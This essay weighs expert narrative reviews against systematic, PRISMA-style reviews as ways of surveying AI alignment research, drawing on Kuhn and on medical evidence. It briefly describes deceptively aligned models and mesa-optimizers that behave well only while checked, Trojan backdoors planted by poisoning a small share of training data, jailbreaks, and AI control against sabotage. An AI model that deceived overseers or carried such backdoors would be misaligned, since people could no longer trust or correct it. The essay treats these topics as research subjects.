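# The Case for Expert Judgment in Reviewing AI Alignment Research

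## What literature reviews do, and what a pre-paradigmatic field is

*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji and colleagues (2023), defines alignment research as work that aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Newcomers to the field and donors deciding which groups to fund cannot read all of its literature. They have to start from someone else's selection, such as a survey, a reading list or a yearly roundup, and must decide whose selection to trust.

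In 2026 a former quantitative trader, about a month into studying the field, tried to survey its literature without a guide by having Anthropic's model Claude build a database. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes the method. Claude first gathered about 350 papers from its own searches and from existing lists. The former trader then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all, and had Claude read and summarize the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, but it is still a selection. The former trader acknowledges that it leans toward the 350 starting papers and under-represents blog posts, and a commenter pointed out that it had nothing from Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The former trader also thinks most of the papers are not substantive, so a reader with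 the whole list still has to find the good ones.

Alignment research is growing quickly. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and counted 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. AI safety is broader than alignment (it includes deliberate misuse, for instance), so the count overstates the amount of alignment research at those conferences. It also misses a great deal published elsewhere. Researchers post preprints on the server arXiv, AI companies publish their own reports, and much of the argument happens on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and on the larger community site LessWrong. According to Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, people use many media so that ideas travel faster, but this makes the field opaque to newcomers. Some work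 never becomes public. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue from the research firm Arb Research, leaves out what it calls "gdoc samizdat", drafts that colleagues pass around as shared documents.

### How a systematic review works

A systematic review summarizes studies by following a stated procedure for finding them, choosing which to include, extracting their data and combining the results, so that others can repeat it. For example, a team might use one to find out whether a person judges a question better after watching two AI models argue opposite sides of it.

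1. The team fixes the question, narrowly enough that a given study either bears on it or doesn't. "Does debate work?" is too loose. "Do people who read a debate between two models pick the correct answer more often than people who read one model's advice?" will do.
2. Before searching, the team writes a protocol. This is the plan for everything that follows, and it contains the inclusion criteria, the written rules that decide which works enter the review. Some teams register the protocol publicly, so that readers can see whether they changed the rules after looking at the results.
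3. The team turns the question into a search string, a combination of terms such as "debate" AND "language model" AND ("judge" OR "oversight"), and runs it in named databases on a recorded date. Many teams add snowballing: they follow the references and citations of the works they have already chosen.
4. Screening comes next. Reviewers go through titles and abstracts, throw out what is plainly irrelevant, and read the remainder in full against the criteria. Ideally two people do this independently and then settle their disagreements.
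5. From each surviving study the team extracts the same facts onto the same form: how many judges took part, which models argued, how often the judges were right with and without the debate.
6. The team appraises how far to trust each study. A study whose authors tried five setups and reported only the best one deserves less weight than its headline number suggests.
7. Last comes the synthesis. Where the results are comparable, the team can pool them statistically, which is a meta-analysis. Where they aren't, it groups and compares them in tables and prose.

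The usual standard for reporting a systematic review is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). It dates from 2009, and *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) revised it into the current 27-item checklist. Reviewers who follow it print the full search strategy for every database, state how many people screened each record, and preferably draw a flow diagram from the records found to the studies kept. They also list studies that seemed to meet the criteria but didn't, with the reason for excluding each one. Other items cover funding, competing interests and changes to the protocol. The companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, gives the purpose as letting others replicate or update the review.

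PRISMA is a standard for reporting only. Page and colleagues say they did not write it to guide how reviews are conducted, and that it should not be used to grade their quality. A team can do a poor search and still report it well. They also designed PRISMA mainly for studies of health interventions, though they think many of the items apply to other questions.

Researchers have already used the method on topics in and around alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) started with 128 papers from a search and first screening, then added more, but did not follow the bibliographies of the additions, to keep the job manageable. A second screening removed 87 of the resulting 172 papers, leaving 85 to analyze in full. A reader who doubts the result can trace these steps in the paper's PRISMA flow diagram.

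A second case shows that a search string can miss relevant studies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The search procedure yielded 112 studies. The authors then used a separate targeted search to add seven more, which they regarded as influential or foundational. Several of these used older vocabulary that the string did not match, and some were outside the databases. Nothing in the procedure indicated that studies were missing, so somebody had to suspect it before looking for them.

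According to *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?*, a paper about genetically modified organisms, a systematic review also usually needs a team and takes months, and it is hard to fix the question at the start when the topic keeps changing.

### How a narrative review differs

In a narrative review, the author chooses and interprets the sources without following a fixed, published procedure. Typically, an expert starts from what they have read and what colleagues recommend, groups the works by idea, leaves out what seems minor, and argues for an interpretation of the whole. *Using COVID-19 Pandemic as a Prism*, a methodological study of research on physical activity, describes a study's relevance as depending on the expert's own sense of its importance. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* calls the narrative review the most common type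 of review in medical journals and credits it with covering broad topics that a narrow clinical question would not.

In the debate example, a narrative reviewer could discuss a purely theoretical paper on why honest debaters ought to win, a forum post arguing that they won't, and a reply in the comments that changed several people's minds. The inclusion criteria above would exclude all three, because none of them reports an experiment with human judges. But a reader of the narrative review cannot tell whether the reviewer read and rejected a missing paper or never saw it. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* also argues that a review is hard or impossible to repeat without a method set in advance. Medical researchers have argued about this since 1987, when Cynthia Mulrow criticized the reviews in their journals.

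### Kuhn on sciences before their first paradigm

The medical argument concerns fields whose members mostly agree on what a good study looks like. But alignment researchers often call their own field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, for Kuhn, is an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* was one. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievement yet, and its researchers do not share basic concepts, problems, methods and standards of success.

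Kuhn describes the pre-paradigmatic stage in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Before Newton, one school of optics took light to be particles given off by objects, another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and another explained it by something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best, and either made ad hoc additions to cover the others or left them for later. No writer could assume shared beliefs, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature.

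Fact-gathering also suffers without a paradigm. Kuhn argues that every fact that might bear on the subject looks about as relevant as every other, so people collect whatever is easiest to find. Seventeenth-century natural histories listed the heat produced by mixing substances, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for theory. They also left out important facts. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, an effect that looked mechanical but was electrical repulsion.

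The chaff example shows a problem for anyone who reviews a young field. Inclusion criteria assume a view of what is relevant. A compiler of that period who followed an explicit rule for "electrical effects" would have left the chaff out, and an expert compiler with no rule left it out as well.

The confusion over electricity ended because one school's narrow focus happened to be productive. Its members thought of electricity as a fluid and so cared mostly about conduction, although their theory explained many known cases of attraction and repulsion poorly. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that at least two people developed independently in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory, though it still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.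 Once his theory was accepted, electricians had guidance on which experiments were worth doing, and what Kuhn calls the "constant reiteration of fundamentals" stopped. Fields have usually acquired specialist journals, learned societies and a place in the curriculum at about the same stage. Before then, a reviewer has to work without much of the sorting that these institutions do.

Kuhn admitted in the book's preface that he had drawn the line between the two periods too simply, since each early school works under something much like a paradigm of its own.

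### How the word reached alignment

The label "pre-paradigmatic" seems to have spread as a warning to newcomers. In the introduction to the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin Leech recalls being told that the field was pre-paradigmatic when he entered it about five years earlier, and adds that the live agendas had changed completely since. By April 2023, shminux's *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a LessWrong post about forecasts of human extinction, called the description "generally accepted" in alignment circles. Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, explains on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems they want a paradigm for. Ji and colleagues similarly say, without using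 Kuhn's term, that a shared goal holds the field together, whereas a shared methodology holds other fields together.

People may not mean anything precise by "pre-paradigmatic." One speaker in *Conversation about paradigms*, a LessWrong dialogue, doubts that those who use the word share a precise model and suspects that most of them haven't read Kuhn. Researchers also dispute whether the label fits AI alignment.

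Because the field has no common theory, researchers sort its work by research agenda, a line of work with a shared aim or method that often spans several papers and groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes one such agenda, debate, which aims to get trustworthy work out of AI systems that nobody has reason to trust. It relies on the idea that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.

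Supporters of different agendas often disagree because of a crux, a question whose answer would change which side someone takes. One crux for many people is whether we can learn much about far more capable models from experiments on today's. A researcher who came to think we can't would lose the main reason for running those experiments and might well turn to theory.

Choosing among agendas before the results are in takes research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A supervisor relies on it when steering a student from one experiment to another before either has produced any data. *Research Taste*, the Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as an intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. That definition doesn't explain how others could tell, before the results are in, that someone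 has it.

Some people think only a reviewer with research taste can usefully summarize a pre-paradigmatic field, by finding the questions its main disagreements depend on and separating promising agendas from dead ends. Others think a selection nobody can check is unreliable whoever makes it, so reviewers should follow explicit search and inclusion rules. A middle position keeps the expert's judgment but requires an accountable selection, meaning that reviewers disclose enough about their rules, conflicts of interest and omissions for others to check and correct them.

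## The argument for relying on a reviewer's judgment

The argument for having an expert review alignment research, without a fixed procedure, has four steps:

1. Alignment researchers don't share questions, vocabulary or measures of success.
2. A team needs all of these before it can start a systematic review. The question decides which studies are relevant, the vocabulary goes into the search string, and the measures decide what the team extracts and compares.
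3. So whoever writes the procedure has to supply them, and will take them from their own view of the field.
4. A reviewer with a well-developed view can state it and argue for it, while a team following a procedure builds its view into the inclusion criteria without comment. Since somebody's view will shape the review either way, readers are better off with an expert's, openly stated.

Suppose a team wants to review methods for detecting deception by language models. Arb Research notes in its 2025 catalogue that some researchers require intent before they call a model deceptive, while others only ask whether the model states something it believes to be false. The team has to pick a definition before it can decide which papers to include. It has to base that choice on what it thinks the danger is, because no measurement can show which definition to use.

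### The same argument in medicine and public health

Medical researchers have argued about the later steps for years, with much more evidence available. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* found that highly ranked medical journals publish more narrative reviews than systematic ones. *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?* (Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud, 2018) objects to the survey's assumption that systematic reviews are better.

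They think systematic and narrative reviews serve different purposes. A systematic review summarizes data, which a doctor needs when deciding how to treat a particular disease in a particular group of patients. A narrative review interprets and criticizes a literature, mainly to deepen understanding of it. They base this on a distinction, which they trace to Wittgenstein, between problems that call for data and problems that call for clarification and insight. A meta-analysis gives probabilities that help predict a treatment's effects, while a narrative review offers what they call "plausible truth", an argument good enough to convince other experts.

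Greenhalgh and colleagues complain that in systematic reviews the thinking comes too late. A team finds hundreds or thousands of studies and cuts them to a handful before anyone considers what they mean together. Reviewers then mistake diligent searching and tabulating for quality, and may never examine the unstated assumptions in the papers. Greenhalgh and colleagues also make the point in step 3, that how to frame a topic and which questions to ask are not self-evident, and they add that freedom from bias is little use if the review asked the wrong question. They cite a study of systematic reviews that a Norwegian national center produced for policymakers. In most cases the evidence covered only a fraction of the relevant policy questions.

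Their main example is telehealth for heart failure, meaning remote monitoring and care. One of the three had written a narrative review of this literature and found 32 systematic reviews, 7 systematic reviews of systematic reviews and 6 very large trials. Almost all of them recommended more trials of the same narrow kind to measure the size of telehealth's effect. The narrative review instead examined why so few patients and clinics had adopted it. It pointed to patients' other illnesses and priorities, and to organizational and regulatory obstacles, and concluded that more trials comparing patients with and without the technology were unlikely to explain the low adoption.

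This is a good example of a question that a whole literature had missed, although the evidence comes from the reviewer's own work. It also depended on a large body of systematic reviews for the narrative reviewer to interpret. Alignment has nothing like 32 systematic reviews of one intervention, so a narrative reviewer there has to interpret the research without that groundwork. The paper concludes that the two kinds of review complement each other. *SANRA*, which presents a quality scale for narrative reviews, similarly holds that systematic reviews are better for specific questions but that medicine will continue to need good narrative ones.

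Critics say that narrative reviewers cherry-pick. Greenhalgh and colleagues accept that this worry is legitimate, but answer that a good reviewer selects what matters for decisions, including which research to fund next.

This doesn't answer the worry by itself, because a reviewer who picks studies to support a favorite agenda will also claim to have chosen what matters, and a reader who sees only the finished review can't tell whether that claim is true. They give a better answer when they say that reviewers who interpret should make their own position clear enough for readers to see why they chose this perspective and these studies. Some kinds of narrative review already have explicit methods and quality standards. A meta-narrative review, for instance, traces how ideas rose and fell within different research communities, which would suit a field divided by agenda.

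Petticrew (2015) writes from within the systematic tradition, but criticizes its narrow questions in *Time to rethink the systematic review catechism?*. He works on public health, where interventions are often complicated social changes, and thinks asking whether such a change "works" is often meaningless. He would rather ask what happened when people tried it in different places, and how the effects came about. Reviewers usually name two or three primary outcomes in advance, which stops them from searching the data for a positive result. But this restriction is unhelpful if the aim is to describe everything an intervention changed, and the people affected often disagree about which outcome is primary.

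Excluding weak studies can also remove a whole class of solutions. In one review of ways to get people cycling and walking, the randomized trials covered simple measures such as leaflets, while the evidence on bigger changes such as better transport services was observational. A reviewer who accepted only randomized trials would have missed the evidence on those bigger changes. Similarly, an alignment review that accepted only controlled experiments would keep methods for adjusting today's models but lose most of the work on far more capable ones, since nobody can run experiments on those models yet.

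Petticrew even questions the exhaustive search. Returns usually diminish quickly, and trials that are hard to find tend to be smaller and of lower quality. A reviewer could instead stop searching when new studies no longer add ideas, although this introduces bias if the reviewer stops as soon as the conclusions look favorable. A team could write all of these changes to systematic reviewing into a protocol, so step 2 is too strong. A team needs shared measures to pool results in a meta-analysis, but not to follow a stated procedure for a broad question.

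### Finding cruxes

One thing an expert reviewer might do better than a procedure is find the questions that disagreements depend on. Arb Research does this in its entry on "iterative alignment", its name for adjusting a model by optimizing its outputs. The teams that finish models at most AI companies do this, and Arb puts the number of people at more than 500. Its summary of why the approach might be enough contains about a dozen assumptions, including these:

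- Progress is generally smooth. Developers would then probably see small failures before large ones.
- Training doesn't produce mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for.
- Models find it hard to deceive people without practice, so early attempts should be clumsy enough to catch.
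- Models learn roughly the concepts that people use, so that training for honesty picks out what people mean by honesty.

Each of these could be a crux. Someone who expects mesa-optimizers will worry that this training produces a model that behaves well only while developers are checking, and will want to fund something else. A team filling in an extraction form could easily miss this, because researchers can report a training method and its scores without mentioning that they assume deception is hard.

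The list is Arb's reconstruction, and people on those teams might reject parts of it. Arb's editors say they are specialists in almost none of the areas they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. So finding cruxes clearly takes judgment, but perhaps more of the kind that comes from reading widely than from years of work on one agenda.

An earlier comparison, published in 2020 by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, was more structured. It assessed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI on the same four criteria: whether the training objective is a good one (outer alignment), whether the trained model will pursue it (inner alignment), whether developers can afford the training compared with less safe methods, and whether the finished system will perform well enough to compete.

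Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, point out that all eleven proposals rely on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, to prevent deception. If interpretability tools can't detect deception in very capable models, all eleven proposals fail for the same reason, even though they seem independent. A reader would struggle to notice this from any one proposal. Hubinger used judgment to decide which four tests mattered, but once he had written them down, anyone could apply them to a twelfth proposal or dispute his answers for the first eleven.

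### Separating promising work from dead ends

A reviewer's second job is to decide which work is worth a reader's time. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks the field as a whole gets this wrong. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on a paradigm and progress faster, but he thinks researchers instead gathered around problems on which progress is easy to show.

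He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a trustworthy report of what a model internally represents as true. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate and gets small, tangible results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see his output, so he stays. Funders find it easy to tell whether Bob has produced something and very hard to tell whether it helps, so over time the field fills with people like Bob, even if everyone is honest.

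Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it and then find reasons to work on an easier one. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

If he is right about the selection, a review based on counts of papers or citations would have the same problem, because the counts would largely reflect which questions are easy to publish on. Arb Research's editors admit that they try to include early work that is hard to evaluate but mostly fail, and instead capture problems on which people can already write papers. Only a reviewer with an independent idea of what the hard problems are could correct for this bias.

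But plenty of informed people think Wentworth's idea is wrong. A later review posted under *The Field of AI Alignment* says that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization, because people sensibly work where they can make progress. The same reviewer thinks most of the post reflects a difference in taste between Wentworth and the average researcher. Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful, but thinks researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at "the problem". And an organizer of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth praises as an exception, called such blanket dismissals silly and listed debate among the work that matters.

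In the original discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one commenter objected to the Alice and Bob story. The commenter argued that the known theoretical objections don't rule out either debate or eliciting latent knowledge, and that people often give up on an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Another brought up the history of AI. Critics with expertise and strong taste used to dismiss neural networks, the approach that ended up working. They insisted that the networks only learned surface patterns and that scaling them up was no progress toward real intelligence.

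Wentworth replied that he doesn't mind if 90% of the work is bad, as it is in most fields, but he complained that the most successful work is bad too. He proposed asking whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. He and the commenter partly agreed about how interpretability does on that test. The commenter thought it might eventually work or might be a dead end, and Wentworth thought the field could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

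This exchange is more useful than the verdict that started it, because it gives readers a test they can apply themselves. The post takes its central claim, that most of the field is streetlighting, as given and links to other posts for the arguments. A donor who wants to rely on a reviewer with good taste therefore has to choose between Wentworth and his critics, and the argument for expert judgment doesn't help them choose. How often experts pick the right projects is an empirical question with its own evidence.

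### Connecting ideas that use different words

The third job is to notice when two pieces of work are about the same thing. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to act by imitating a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to take over. It works like this:

1. The program keeps many models of how the demonstrator behaves, and weights each by how plausible it is given what the demonstrator has done so far.
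2. At each moment it takes the few most plausible models. For every possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of them assigns.
3. It chooses an action with those probabilities. Where the models disagree the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the program uses the remainder as its chance of asking the demonstrator.

Say there are two plausible models. One gives "send the email" a probability of 0.9, "wait" 0.1 and "delete the files" 0. The other gives "send the email" 0.2, "wait" 0 and "delete the files" 0.8. The program sends the email with probability 0.2, never deletes the files on its own, and asks the human with probability 0.8.

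Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability stays bounded when the program takes over. They also prove that the program asks for help less and less. In a toy example with about half a million possible demonstrator models, a travel agent's clients leave if they get bad restaurant recommendations. Over 20 runs, the program asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

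This matters for alignment because one of the plausible models could be a mesa-optimizer. It might match the demonstrator perfectly until it had a chance to do damage, so its past behavior would give no reason to discard it. But as long as an accurate model of the demonstrator is also among the top few, taking the minimum in step 2 blocks any action the demonstrator would never take.

A reader could easily miss this. The abstract is about imitation learning and mentions safety only in its last sentence, and the related work section covers imitation learning and nearby topics. The string "mesa" appears nowhere in the paper, although the authors explain in an Alignment Forum post that the work is about mesa-optimizers. A reviewer who compared AI safety organizations for donors noticed the mismatch in 2021, wondered whether the journal's referees had caused it, and complained that it made the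 paper's importance much harder to see. The same reviewer also doubted whether the accurate model would be among the top few at the start, which the safety result requires.

So a search of papers for "mesa-optimizer" would have missed this one, but a reviewer who read both the paper and the forum post did not miss it. A better procedure, searching the Alignment Forum and following its links, could also have found the paper, because the authors had made the connection in public. But the team would have needed to know beforehand that alignment researchers explain their papers on forums, which is the sort of thing an experienced reader knows and a standard list of databases leaves out.

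Thomas and Eli describe a further-reaching connection, between Trojans and deceptive alignment. Researchers on machine-learning security study Trojans, hidden triggers that make a network behave strangely on a few specific inputs. An attacker can plant one by corrupting perhaps 300 of 3 million training examples. A deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, would look much the same from outside, behaving normally on almost every input and very differently on a few. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used this similarity to create a competition on present systems that addresses a worry about future ones. A search string contains only the words its writer has thought of, so a search about deception won't include "Trojan" unless somebody has noticed the similarity.

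### Is alignment really pre-paradigmatic?

All of this assumes step 1, that alignment researchers lack shared questions, vocabulary and measures. One alignment researcher, commenting on a LessWrong post about paradigms, says they have seen alignment called "pre-paradigmatic" almost only by rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good). The researcher reads widely outside both groups and thinks the label reflects those groups more than it reflects alignment.

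The commenter's explanation is about incentives. Some funders in effective altruism say they want pre-paradigmatic research, which gives the people they fund a reason never to leave that stage. Posts that take tentative first steps toward a new paradigm get many upvotes, while posts that use an existing one to design something seldom do. A researcher who regards every existing paradigm as fundamentally flawed also has an excuse not to read anyone else's work.

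This is one person's impression, from someone who writes the kind of post that gets few upvotes. The idea behind the label also appears elsewhere, for instance in the academic survey by Ji and colleagues. Still, the point about incentives applies to reviewers too, because anyone who would rather not have their selection checked would find it convenient to believe that the field has no agreed standards.

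In the same discussion, someone suggested that interpretability and work on biased datasets were paradigmatic, but agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goals and agency) was not. The commenter agreed about the first two because machine-learning researchers in general now accept them, but said that agent foundations also had a paradigm, shared by a smaller group. This fits Kuhn's admission that each early school works under something like a paradigm.

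Another alignment researcher agrees that the field is pre-paradigmatic but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this. Wentworth had advised researchers in such a field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, or basic ways of looking at the problem. The other researcher objects that, for Kuhn, paradigms win not through discussion but by solving problems that rival schools already consider important, as Franklin did with the Leyden jar. On this view, researchers should find out which problems the other schools want solved and solve some of them.

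If that is right, a reviewer can look for results that have changed the minds of people who favored a different approach, which is more definite than looking for a promising frame. The reviewer could partly identify these results from the record, by checking who cites a result, who builds on it and who has publicly changed position. Interpreting this evidence would take some judgment, but much less than predicting which frame will succeed.

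Parts of the field already share measures:

- Imitation learning has them in its theory. Cohen and colleagues can compare earlier methods by how many demonstrations each needs to reach a given error rate. For episodes of length T and error rate ε, one method needs on the order of T³/ε labels and a later one only T log(T³/ε).
- Entrants in a Trojan competition face a common task: find the hidden triggers, or plant ones that nobody else can find.
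- Work on truthfulness has common sets of test questions.
- Research on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, can count how many attacks succeed.
- AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it, has two obvious things to measure: the useful work done and the sabotage that gets through.

In agent foundations, by contrast, theorists seem to lack reliable feedback on whether they are moving toward anything useful or just producing good mathematics, according to a commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment*.

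Step 1 therefore holds for the field as a whole but not for several areas within it. In those areas a team can write a search string, extract the same numbers from each study and compare them, though they may be the wrong numbers. Thomas and Eli worry that entrants in the Trojan competition will find tricks that win now but fail on much more capable systems. A systematic review could rank the entries correctly without addressing that worry, so someone still has to judge whether the measure is worth tracking.

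### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument establishes that no procedure removes judgment from a review. Somebody has to choose the question, the definitions and the places to search, and in alignment those choices are unusually contested. But this isn't enough to show that readers should rely on an expert instead of a procedure.

One gap in the argument is its contrast between an open reviewer and a silent procedure. A protocol may not explain why a team included only experiments with human judges, but it states the rule, so a reader can object that the rule leaves out theory. A narrative reviewer may explain their view of the field at length without saying which papers they rejected. The claim in step 4 is only that an expert *can* be open about their view, and many won't bother.

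Thomas and Eli helped readers judge how much weight to give their opinions. They kept their descriptions of each group's work separate from their opinions and labeled each opinion with its owner. They disclosed that Wentworth had mentored Thomas during the program where he wrote most of the document, that they knew little about most academic alignment work, and that the length of an entry reflected their own knowledge and not the quality of the research. They also gave probabilities. Thomas thought that one well-known approach, in which an AI system defers to people because it is uncertain what they want, might make sense for systems built without deep learning. But he was about 95% confident that deep learning would lead to human-level AI. With deep learning, he thought the hard part was getting a system to try to do what people want, which the approach leaves unsolved. Because he gave the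 95% figure, readers who disagree with it can tell how much of his verdict to discard.

Eli and Thomas also disagreed about research into the methodology of alignment. Eli was more positive about it, and suggested this was because he expected advanced AI later, with a median of 25 to 30 years away, which would leave time for indirect work to become useful. Readers who expect it much sooner can see that this reason doesn't apply to them. If only one of the two had written the review, or if they had averaged their opinions, readers would not have learned that the value of this research depends on how much time is left before advanced AI.

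The second gap is that even if judgment is unavoidable, one person's judgment may not be enough. Kuhn's early electricians missed the rebounding chaff because they shared an idea of what counted as electrical, and another expert with the same idea would have missed it too. When a field's schools disagree about which problems are real, a single reviewer usually belongs to one of them. Steps 1 to 3 support asking several reviewers from different schools at least as strongly as they support trusting one.

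Relying on reviewers' judgment doesn't mean they may leave it unrecorded, and the writers who do most to defend judgment here agree. Greenhalgh and colleagues want the interpreter's position made plain. Petticrew casts doubt on the focused question, the exhaustive search, the preset outcomes and the exclusion of weak studies, but he names transparency of methods as the main non-negotiable principle, so that anyone can see and challenge how a reviewer selected and weighed the evidence. He applies the motto "take nobody's word for it" to systematic reviewers as much as to other experts.

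## The argument for explicit, repeatable review methods

A donor who has to choose between Wentworth and his critics is in much the same position as Andy Oxman was when he worked as a general practitioner in a remote community. Oxman had no time to read the original research on most of his patients' problems, so he relied on reviews in textbooks and journals. When these disagreed, for instance about high blood pressure, he went by the prestige of the author, the institution or the journal. He explains in Oxman and Guyatt (2014), *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences*, a conversation with his former thesis supervisor, that this worked badly because he wasn't always a good judge of prestige, people of equal prestige often disagreed, and he saw no reason to think prestigious people weigh evidence with less bias than anyone else.

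Supporters of explicit methods want to give readers something they can check. A donor can check whether a paper meets a written rule and can rerun a search, but can't easily tell whether Wentworth has good taste in research. The argument assumes only that even honest experts sometimes make mistakes that neither they nor their readers notice, and there is good evidence of this in medicine.

### How medical researchers lost faith in unaided experts

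In *The medical review article*, Mulrow (1987) assessed 50 reviews, published in four major medical journals between June 1985 and June 1986, against eight explicit criteria adapted from published guidelines. Seventeen reviews met three of the criteria, 32 met four or five, and one met six. Forty had a clear purpose and 37 had a clear conclusion, but only one clearly explained how its information had been found, selected and validated. Readers of the other 49 could not learn in any detail how the expert had reached a conclusion.

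Huth, the editor of the journal that published this study, at first rejected it. He recalls in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* that he changed his mind and ran it with an editorial asking for more scientific rigor. When Oxman surveyed medical editors around that time for his master's thesis, most told him that they relied on experts rather than scientific methods. One said that his committee controlled the quality of manuscripts "before they are even written!" by choosing qualified reviewers. Only one editor required scientific methods, and he said that his journal published very few reviews as a result.

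Practice changed slowly. *The medical review article revisited* (McAlister, Clark and colleagues, 1999) assessed all 158 reviews of clinical topics that six general medical journals published in 1996. Two met all ten criteria, and the median review met one. The criteria differed from Mulrow's, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show whether reviews had got better or worse.

Both studies measured how well reviewers reported and used methods, and a review without a methods section can still be right. To find out whether unaided experts gave bad advice, somebody had to compare their conclusions with something independent. Antman and colleagues did this in 1992 for treatments of heart attacks:

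1. They collected the randomized trials of each treatment and redid the meta-analysis every time a new trial came out. This is a cumulative meta-analysis, and it gives the date at which the pooled trials first showed that a treatment worked or did harm.
2. They collected review articles and textbook chapters that clinical experts had written over about 30 years, and recorded what each one recommended.
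3. They compared the recommendations with what the pooled trials could have shown at the time.

Drummond Rennie, who handled the paper as an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and Iain Chalmers summarize the results in *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, a 2009 commentary for the James Lind Library. More than half the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific cases, only 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked. Seven years after the pooled trials had firmly established that the drugs cut deaths by about 20%, 14 reviews still left them out or called them experimental. The delay was ten years for antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming. The experts also missed dangers. The pooled trials showed that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths, and some experts kept recommending treatments that did nothing or were potentially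 harmful.

Nobody had done most of these cumulative analyses when the experts were writing, so faulting the experts could be called hindsight. A cautious expert might also reasonably wait for a large trial before trusting a pool of small ones. But waiting gained nothing in the case of clot-dissolving drugs. Lau and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, found that two very large trials, with 11,712 and 17,187 patients, left the already established evidence unchanged. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the delays either, since experts were still slow to recommend antiplatelet drugs six years after a meta-analysis was published.

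Slawson and Shaughnessy (1997), in *Obtaining useful information from expert based sources*, suggest that experts lag behind the evidence because they tend to trust their own experience over trials of what happens to patients, and because review writers tend to write their conclusions first and then look for references to support them. They cite at least four randomized trials which found that patching a scratched eye makes the pain worse and delays healing. Some ophthalmologists replied in a journal's letters pages that their institution had always patched eyes and would continue to. Slawson and Shaughnessy also mention a study of review articles which found that 24% of the cited papers were summarized incorrectly. A widely used handbook on antimicrobial drugs advised against a treatment for ear infections and cited a source that stated the opposite. Both authors still value experts for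 unusual cases and for questions that no trial has addressed.

Oxman and Guyatt (1993), in *The Science of Reviewing Research*, looked at how reviewers' expertise and prior opinions relate to the quality of their reviews. Oxman later counted the paper among the pair's efforts to draw attention to the shortcomings of relying on experts to synthesize research. Greenhalgh (1997), in *How to read a paper*, wrote more bluntly that experts who know what the answer "ought" to be are less able than non-experts to review their own subject objectively. She co-wrote the defense of narrative reviews 21 years later.

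I would be careful with "less able", because it depends on what counts as a good review.

 

Oxman and Guyatt (1991) validated an index of review quality partly by checking that reviews scored higher when their authors reported more rigorous methods. An expert who gives the right answer from memory scores badly on such an index, while a novice who searches diligently but misreads the papers may score well. The heart-attack study is stronger evidence because it compared the experts' advice with what happened to patients.

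Alignment research has no outcome equivalent to those deaths, and nobody can name the year in which pooled trials showed that debate works, so nobody can calculate how far a reviewer lags behind the evidence. The findings about reviewers' habits apply more readily to alignment. A reviewer in any field can start from the conclusion, misreport a source or fail to describe the search, and these mistakes will probably take longer to discover in a field without agreed outcomes.

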